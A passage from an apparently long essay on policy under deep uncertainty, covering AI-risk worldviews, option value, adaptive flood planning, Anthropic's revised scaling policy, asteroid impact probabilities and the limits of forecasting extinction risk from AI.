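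In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI. They regard it as a transformative technology, like electricity, that will spread over decades and that people can keep under control. Their opponents think it may lead to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research is unlikely to produce a consensus, because each side's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another, and that compromise will not work either, because defences against one danger can worsen the other. A government that fears superintelligence will want to concentrate control over AI in a few hands, but if the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, concentrating power adds to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider estimates of AI risk too poorly founded for cost-benefit analysis.

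They want policymakers to choose measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, and to avoid restrictions on freedom that people could reasonably reject. That leads them to resilience, which they take from Marchant and Stevens and extend. It should make harm less severe when it occurs, and also make harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model. They sort the measures into four groups:

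- **Societal resilience:** protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Groundwork for defence and policymaking:** research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- **Defences that help however AI develops:** early-warning systems, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
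- **Measures that suit AI as a normal technology:** more competition, including the open release of models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the measures in the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people on all sides can support them. They admit that open models, competition and the other measures in the last group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously, while improving their readiness to change course.

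This advice is hard to defend by their own standard of robustness, because a measure that would be harmful if they are wrong about superintelligence is not robust. A government that follows it is betting on their worldview. Being ready to change course helps with competition rules, which a legislature can amend, but much less with open models, because nobody can control where the copies go once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

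They argue in defence that the alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is also dangerous. Nonproliferation means any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences or a ban on open models. They think it is infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of given ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to keep getting harsher. It would also leave many users dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one model would expose all its users at once, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. These are good reasons to doubt that nonproliferation could work for long, but weaker reasons not to use it to gain a few years, especially if people spend that time building defences.

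The standard of general acceptance favors the camp that opposes restrictions. If one camp wants to restrict a technology and the other doesn't, a government that adopts only policies both accept will leave the technology unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that in a liberal democracy, those who want to restrict freedom must justify doing so. Many people accept this, but it is a moral premise about which side should prevail when they disagree, and people who fear extinction may reject it because everyone would share the harm.

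They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. This is in some tension with their expectation that evidence will not resolve the conflict between worldviews. The two claims could both be true, since research may persuade officials who belong to neither camp even if it changes no minds within the camps. But if research can persuade those officials, a government has less reason to treat the dispute as permanent, and more reason to prepare for what it will do if one side turns out to be right.

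The critical essay of 2026 provides some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's political claim. It rejects their view of AI almost entirely and argues that the possible harm is so great that even a low probability of it would deserve priority. Yet it also says that their conclusions about resilience may be correct for other reasons, chiefly that a country should not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons. This is the kind of agreement Lindblom described. Such agreement is harder to reach when the two sides want different amounts of the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that ordinary defences against bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. Even if they are right, a government that expects AI to multiply the number of capable attackers will want much more of those defences than one that does not.

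### Which capacities to build

Wealth and knowledge also create new dangers, as the mousepox experiment showed. Karnofsky accepts that development in some fields can increase risk, but his argument is about growth in general. Governments usually make narrower decisions, such as which laboratories to fund.

One response is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from ancient China, where the followers of Mo Zi hoped to make aggressive war impractical. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught cities under attack how to defend themselves. This kept the benefits of new knowledge while steering it towards defence, but they had to know what kind of attack to expect. Today, a government that wants to favour protective research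 must decide whether, for instance, a new technique for editing viruses will mostly help vaccine makers or weapons makers.

The same difficulty arises within general capacity itself. Food reserves, vaccine factories, computer security and underground shelters each help against some threats more than others, and a society cannot pay for unlimited amounts of them all. It cannot avoid judging the threats by choosing the capacities that help against the most threats, because the count depends on how people divide up the list. Splitting pandemics into natural, accidental and deliberate ones makes a vaccine factory look three times as useful, just as splitting a danger into fast and slow versions raised its probability under the rule that treats all possibilities as equally likely.

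Supporters of general capacity can reply that some choices need very little information about scenarios. Honest statistics, competent officials and working hospitals help in so many disasters, and are so useful in normal times, that a society should want them on almost any view of the future. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* considers the related question of whether there are many ways to improve the far future or only a few, and reaches no firm conclusion. If there are many, ordinary good government may bring about much of the improvement. If there are few, a society with good hospitals and honest statistics will still have to decide which specialised defences to buy, which requires comparing the threats.

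## The case for acting in steps as evidence arrives

A society that cannot yet compare the threats can try to learn more about them before committing itself. People who favour acting in steps think it should be able to revise its choice among restriction, preparation and carrying on as evidence arrives. They would take cheap, reversible measures now, pay for research into how serious the danger is, and decide in advance which findings would trigger stronger measures. For instance, a government unsure about a new line of virus research might register and inspect the laboratories and announce what result would lead it to close them.

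Acting in steps as evidence arrives resembles the incremental problem-solving of Popper and Lindblom, but they expected people to learn mainly from policies that disappoint. In this approach, the evidence is supposed to come from tests and monitoring before any harm occurs. It could therefore work even against a disaster that would leave no survivors, if the evidence arrives in time and people act on it.

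### What a delay is worth

Suppose a project yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case starting it in either period causes a loss of 150 that nobody can undo. The expected loss from starting is therefore 15. A society can start now or wait for one period:

- If it starts now, it expects 10 + 10 − 15 = 5.
- If it waits and learns the truth, it gives up the first 10. There is a 90% chance that the project turns out to be safe and yields 10 in the second period, and otherwise the society cancels it. Waiting is worth 9.
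- If it waits and learns nothing, starting in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. The society cancels the project and gets 0.

An analyst who compared only starting now with never starting would choose to start now, which is worth 5 rather than 0. Waiting is better than either if it reveals the truth, but if it reveals nothing, the society loses the 5 it would have gained by starting now.

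The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this kind of reasoning in 1974, as did Claude Henry in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the simplest version, in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the land can choose again in the second period, when she knows what it is worth in each use. Write *P* and *D* for the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E for an expected value. The option value, or what it is worth to keep the choice open, is then

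E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

The first term is the payoff she expects if she learns the truth before picking the better use. The second is the payoff she expects if she must choose using only the averages. For the project above, the terms are 9 and 0. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. Nor does the difference depend on her disliking risk. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

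For a society that has already decided to wait, the value of the information is 9. Being able to postpone adds only 4, because the society could otherwise have started at once and expected 5. Fisher treated these two measures as equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. An official deciding whether to delay needs the second measure, the gain from being able to postpone.

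Research seldom reveals the whole truth. Suppose that the study never raises a false alarm but detects a real danger only half the time. The society then has a 5% chance of going ahead with a dangerous project and suffering a net loss of 140, which is an expected loss of 7. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 7 = 2, less than starting now. The study would have to detect a real danger at least 71% of the time for waiting to be worth as much as starting now.

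If the loss is 1,500 instead, starting now is worth −130, so the society should hold back even if it expects to learn nothing. But to justify starting later, it would need a study that catches the danger about 94% of the time. When the stakes are this high, weak evidence does not justify going ahead, and there may never be a good time to lift a restriction that began as temporary.

### When both courses are irreversible

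In 2006, Sunstein used this economics to develop an irreversible harm principle. He argued that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The payment might be the cost of a temporary restriction, or of cutting emissions enough now to keep steeper cuts possible later.

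He acknowledged that precautions can be irreversible too. Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes the same point about equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A government that orders the wrong power stations cannot get its money back, although the carbon dioxide from the old ones also stays in the air for centuries. Option value therefore favours whichever course is easier to undo, which may not be the cautious one. A one-year moratorium on an experiment is easy to lift, but a ban may be hard to reverse if it lasts until the researchers have retired.

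Expecting to learn more tends to favour flexible decisions, which economists call the irreversibility effect. This effect is less general than it first appeared. *Option Value and Flexibility* explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered a special case, in which the benefits of the two periods add up. Larry Epstein pointed out this limitation in 1980. The prospect of learning can also make people less careful today, because they expect to be able to cut back later if the news is bad.

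Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose consumption may cause damage in the future. They found that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly they respond to an uncertain future by saving more, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Under the utility function −1/*c* from the discussion of the dismal theorem, prudence is 3/*c* and risk aversion is 2/*c*, so the condition fails. Quite a few other functions satisfy it, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich call their conditions restrictive but plausible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. The effect is most secure for all-or-nothing choices like the project above, and a single experiment that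 might end the world is closer to that case than gradual pollution is.

Whether to wait depends largely on whether people learn faster than the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple climate model in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of rapid tipping favour early action. According to the book, the empirical literature supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

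*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews models in which warming raises the chance of irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In one model, adding five interacting risks of this kind raised the estimated damage from an extra unit of carbon emissions nearly eightfold. In a version with a single risk, the estimate drops sharply once the change has begun, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. A society that waited for evidence that the ice sheet had started to collapse would therefore have lost much of the reason to cut emissions.

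### Plans that change with the evidence

The two-period calculation assumes a probability of 10%, but nobody would have such a figure under deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without giving any of them a probability. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again. Officials then see which conditions could still defeat each version and decide whether they are likely enough to worry about. That decision requires a judgement of likelihood, but a rough one may be enough. For example, an official may be sure that the chance of a long drought is above 10% without knowing whether it is 20% or 60%.

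A related method, adaptive pathways, arranges measures in sequence. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being enough, and choose early steps that keep several later ones available. They also set triggers for starting the next measure early enough to complete it before the current one fails. Suppose a flood barrier will fail once the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and replacing it takes 15 years. Work must begin at 45 centimetres if the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and at 30 if it rises by two.

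England's Environment Agency took this approach in Thames Estuary 2100, its 2012 plan to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods. The plan assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but included options for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It left open whether to improve the Thames Barrier or build a new one, while the agency monitored sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators. After a ten-year review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040.

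The plan worked as intended, and the review led to earlier action. But conditions on the Thames are unusually good for this method. The sea rises slowly, gauges measure it well, and the public agency that runs the plan doesn't have to worry that spending money on walls will give a rival an advantage.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied robust decision making to the pace of global emissions cuts. They assembled 100 models from published components, with different assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. They ranked the policies by minimax regret, that is, by the largest amount each policy fell short of any model's own best policy.

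In the study published in July 2026, the winning policy reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than a policy that maximises expected welfare with equal weight on every model. After averaging over the uncertain parameters within each model, peak warming under the winning policy averages 2.2°C across the models and does not exceed 2.6°C in any of them. Across all combinations of policy and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C.

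Faster cuts are the better choice because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst case. Most of the highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Minimising the average regret also leads to zero emissions in 2050, so the result does not depend entirely on worst cases.

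Rennels and colleagues had few published estimates of abatement costs to draw on, so they explored how rapid cuts might prove ruinously expensive much less fully than how warming might. A wider range of costs could raise the regret from cutting too fast. Their policies also never change as people learn, so the study does not test a plan with triggers. It is still good evidence that refusing to average across models can favour early action. But a policy that started with fast cuts and relaxed them if the damage proved mild might do better than any of the 100 policies in the study.

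### Triggers in AI policy

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts prepared for governments and first published in full in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on early, limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if officials wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI could leave society unprepared or make protection impossible.

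If-then commitments are meant to avoid the dilemma. A developer or a government names a capability that would make an AI model dangerous and the safeguards it will require if a model gains that capability. Karnofsky, who proposed such commitments in a 2024 report, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do this, its developer must make sure ordinary users cannot easily get that help.

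People who disagree about the danger may still agree on such a rule. Someone who is certain that no model will ever acquire the capability loses nothing by accepting strict conditions for a model that has it, provided the test is accurate. A false alarm would impose those conditions on a model without the capability. The two sides may also disagree about which test to use and how many false alarms and missed detections to tolerate, which brings back part of their original dispute.

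Acting in steps also requires someone to collect the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a high standard of proof can become a reason for delay. They compared some arguments against AI regulation with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to cast doubt on research into their products. The evidence is also likely to be lopsided, because AI companies control much of it and can choose what to publish, and because researchers find it easier to document harms that have happened before than new ones.

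Their remedy is to regulate first in order to learn. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In the two-period example, rules like these raise the chance of learning the truth during a delay. They are also fairly cheap and easy to repeal, so a government can adopt them before it has settled how dangerous AI is. But officials may keep collecting evidence without ever acting on it, unless they have also said what finding would be enough to act on.

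The comparison with tobacco has limits. Epidemiologists could count the smokers who had died, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so anyone who demands equally direct proof of an existential risk has in effect ruled out acting beforehand. On the other hand, a developer that calls the evidence of risk weak because it wants to sell its product may still be right.

### Do triggers hold under pressure?

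Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted an early set of if-then commitments in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of model capability to the safeguards they would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that dropped this general commitment.

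The triggers had some effect while they were in force. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly against people with modest resources who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this at reasonable cost, and that it introduced the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. Other developers adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

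Anthropic found the risk harder to measure than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Delay in the two-period example is useful only if the society learns about the project it is about to start, and these trials gave information about the previous project.

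Another threshold concerned AI that could automate AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before replacing the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It conceded, however, that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that must pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a strong incentive to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

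Some of the required safeguards might also have been impossible for any single company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be coordinating such safeguards by the time they were needed, but it writes that policy moved towards competitiveness and economic growth instead.

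Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends dropping the pledge mainly on the grounds of competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

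The argument could be correct for one company and still be harmful as a general rule. A lone pause may do little to reduce the total risk, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also relies on a developer's judgement that the world is safer with it at the frontier, and developers have commercial reasons to reach that conclusion.

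The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. One is when it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon catch up, in which case it will delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would hurt the company most. An April 2026 update clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But it would have that freedom without a policy, and if-then commitments were meant to settle when a company would pause before it came under pressure not to.

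The company kept more of its procedures for gathering evidence. It now promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also promises to grade its own progress towards public goals for safety, which it does not treat as hard commitments. The reports may help a government set its own triggers, but they do not oblige anyone to respond to their findings.

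People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to such commitments from AI companies. Even if Anthropic was entitled to make the change, the next developer to announce a trigger will find it harder to persuade rivals that it will honor the commitment.

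One company's decision is limited evidence, but it suggests that voluntary triggers are least reliable when they are expensive to obey and the same company decides whether they have been met, pays for the response and can rewrite the rule. These pressures were all weaker for the Thames plan. Anthropic itself thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Legislation could provide this oversight, and if it covered every serious rival, including those abroad, it would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. But governments can also retreat under pressure, and the American government withdrew its revision of Circular A-4 after little more than a year.

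## Can the probabilities be estimated well enough to guide policy?

Astronomers can measure the danger from asteroids far better than Anthropic could measure the danger from its models. They know roughly how often asteroids of each size strike the Earth, including sizes that have never struck in recorded history. People who forecast extinction from AI lack much of what astronomers rely on to make these estimates.

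### How astronomers estimate a rare impact

Small asteroids explode in the atmosphere often enough for people to count them. The 2015 review *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* gives a formula that fits the record: about 3.7 × *E*^(−0.9) impacts a year have an energy of at least *E* kilotons of TNT. That means nearly four a year of one kiloton or more, and each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer. Extending the formula to a megaton or more gives one impact in about 135 years.

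Astronomers can check the extrapolation with telescopes for objects more than about ten metres wide. They count the asteroids near the Earth's orbit, allow for those their surveys would have missed, and calculate how often these asteroids would hit the Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of this kind, estimates about 830 asteroids more than a kilometre across. Each has roughly a one in 500 million chance of striking the Earth in a given year, so one of them should hit about every 640,000 years. An asteroid more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, should hit about every 20,000 years.

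Other methods produce similar estimates. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, followed five million simulated asteroids for 150 years and found three that hit the Earth. This implies an impact by an asteroid over 140 metres about every 11,000 years, though one more or one fewer hit would have changed the rate by a third. They compared their result with seven earlier estimates going back to 1941, and all but one of the eight lie between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year. They conclude that undiscovered asteroids probably move much like the known ones, except possibly objects from outside the solar system.

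Extrapolation can still go wrong. Astronomers who extrapolated from the impact rate for one-kilometre asteroids expected around seven impacts every billion years by asteroids over ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) puts the figure at 0.8, partly because large asteroids reach the Earth's neighbourhood by different routes from smaller ones. The difference matters little for policy, since either rate puts the chance of such an impact in the next century below one in a million. The consequences of a large impact are harder to estimate than its frequency, because researchers have to infer them from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts.

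Astronomers can also calculate the path of each asteroid they find, instead of relying on the average rate. In 1998, when Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids over a kilometre across, astronomers knew of about 200 (some 20% of the total), according to Astronomy (2025). NASA has since counted 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, a slightly higher total than the model's. No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so most of the remaining danger from asteroids of this size comes from the undiscovered 50. Each has a one in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, so their combined risk is about one in ten million a year.

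The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer said the agency had found only about 40% of some 25,000, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts the cost of the space telescope that should complete the search at $1.6 billion and reports that its launch has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

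### The asteroid that had a 3% chance of hitting

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause severe local damage but not to threaten civilisation. NASA's published estimate rose from 1.2% to 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after and 0.005% by 23 February, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8%. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network gave the all-clear in its *Final Notification* (2025).

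Astronomers expect estimates to rise and fall like this. Their first observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth takes up a small part of that band. If the band is 100 times as wide as the Earth, the chance of an impact is about 1%. Further observations might narrow the band to 33 times the Earth's width, which raises the chance to 3% if the Earth is still inside. The next observations usually show that the Earth is outside. Scientific American describes the same pattern for the asteroid Apophis, whose estimated chance of impact peaked at 2.7% after its discovery in 2004 and then fell to zero.

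The 3% estimate was therefore not a mistake. If astronomers followed many asteroids to that point, about one in 33 should go on to hit. People who disagreed about the danger to Earth in early February 2025 only had to wait a few weeks for evidence that settled it. A 4% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon remained until February 2026, when astronomers ruled it out with the James Webb Space Telescope (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, 2026). *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that those observations exclude any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

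### What forecasts of AI extinction lack

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception. They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. They also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a number it cannot justify.

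A forecaster might start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, as an insurer does with similar drivers. Reference classes suggested for AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster with no reference class might still have a theory to work from. Astronomers can use physics to work out which orbits lead to the Earth and how much dust an impact would throw up. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there are no comparable laws. Some researchers have estimated when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the ones in asteroid models, and the estimates don't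 address whether people could control such an AI.

Some estimates of existential risk rest only on the forecaster's judgement. A good record might persuade a sceptic to trust that judgement, but success in predicting elections is poor evidence of skill in predicting extinction, which is unlike any election. Extinction forecasts also take decades to test, and if one came true, nobody would be alive to record that it was correct.

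Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who predict many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

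The number of forecasts needed to tell the two forecasters apart depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Only 1% of events have a true probability below 1%, and the second forecaster scores only slightly worse on those. Averaged over all events, her disadvantage is roughly 0.01² under the logarithmic score and 0.01³ under the Brier score. Luck makes the scores vary by much more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish the two under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

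These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and one set may be easier to predict. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. If all of those events had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 disasters, none of which happens, already looks too pessimistic, since about five would be expected to happen if the forecasts were accurate. Researchers can therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks. But nobody can assemble a set of 500 dangers that resemble extinction from AI and whose outcomes will soon be known.

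They also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they expect an unsure forecaster to report the upper end of her range. However, someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. An official needs that same average to calculate an expected value, so the incentive doesn't make the estimate wrong for that purpose. Their more serious concern is that people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting, and then spend their time among others who share the fear.

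### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, to test whether argument could bring such people closer to agreement. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting mostly political and economic events, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts, with prizes for persuading others. Because nobody could score forecasts for 2100 in time, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

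These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Months of debate changed few minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. By contrast, two astronomers with different worldviews would have reached nearly the same figure for 2024 YR4 by the end of February.

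If they had to trust anyone, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because earlier research found that trained forecasters often outperform specialists. The institute's later checks give little support for this on AI. In 2025 it compared the participants' short-term forecasts with what had happened. AI systems had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not clearly linked to their estimates of the long-term risk.

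The institute reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert in its newer surveys was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters who gave a low chance of extinction mainly because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it. The results don't show that experts underestimate the chance of extinction, however, since AI could advance quickly and remain under control. The 2022 medians are best read as a record of what two groups believed before most of the current evidence existed.

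### When the argument itself may be wrong

Low estimates can be untrustworthy even when they come with a theory. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If experts calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that is only the chance given that their argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The full probability is then

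P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The second term covers mistakes in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and that the chance would be one in 1,000 if this one were flawed. The second term is then one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

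Careful work sometimes contains serious flaws. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. To estimate roughly how often published arguments fail, Ord and his co-authors looked at how often journals retract papers.

Physicists had several arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe: black holes probably would not form, any that did should evaporate, and cosmic rays with similar energies have struck dense stars for billions of years without destroying them. "Probing the Improbable" did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. If two arguments each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is only one in 100 million. Adding a second independent argument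 may therefore be more useful than making the first more precise.

The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose an official hears an argument that AI carries a 50% risk of extinction. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. Her estimate should be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 11%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what she would have believed without it, which may be higher or lower than the argument's figure.

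Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so any estimate adjusted in this way is a guess. They are right, and an official should not present her 11% as a measurement. But leaving out the second term means guessing that it is zero, which is a worse guess when the first term is one in a billion.

### Would better methods help?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of danger. They rated ten estimation methods on how well they use evidence and handle uncertainty, how easily small research groups can apply them, and how useful their results are. No method did well on all four criteria, though adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, did well on all but ease of use. About 45% of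 the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

A formal model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who called for a moratorium on making flu viruses more transmissible, and Ron Fouchier, who does this kind of research, used the same simple model to estimate the chance that such work would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the chance that someone in the laboratory becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads. Their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million, a far wider gap than the one between the medians in the 2022 tournament. Historical data have another weakness as evidence about extinction, because a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it.

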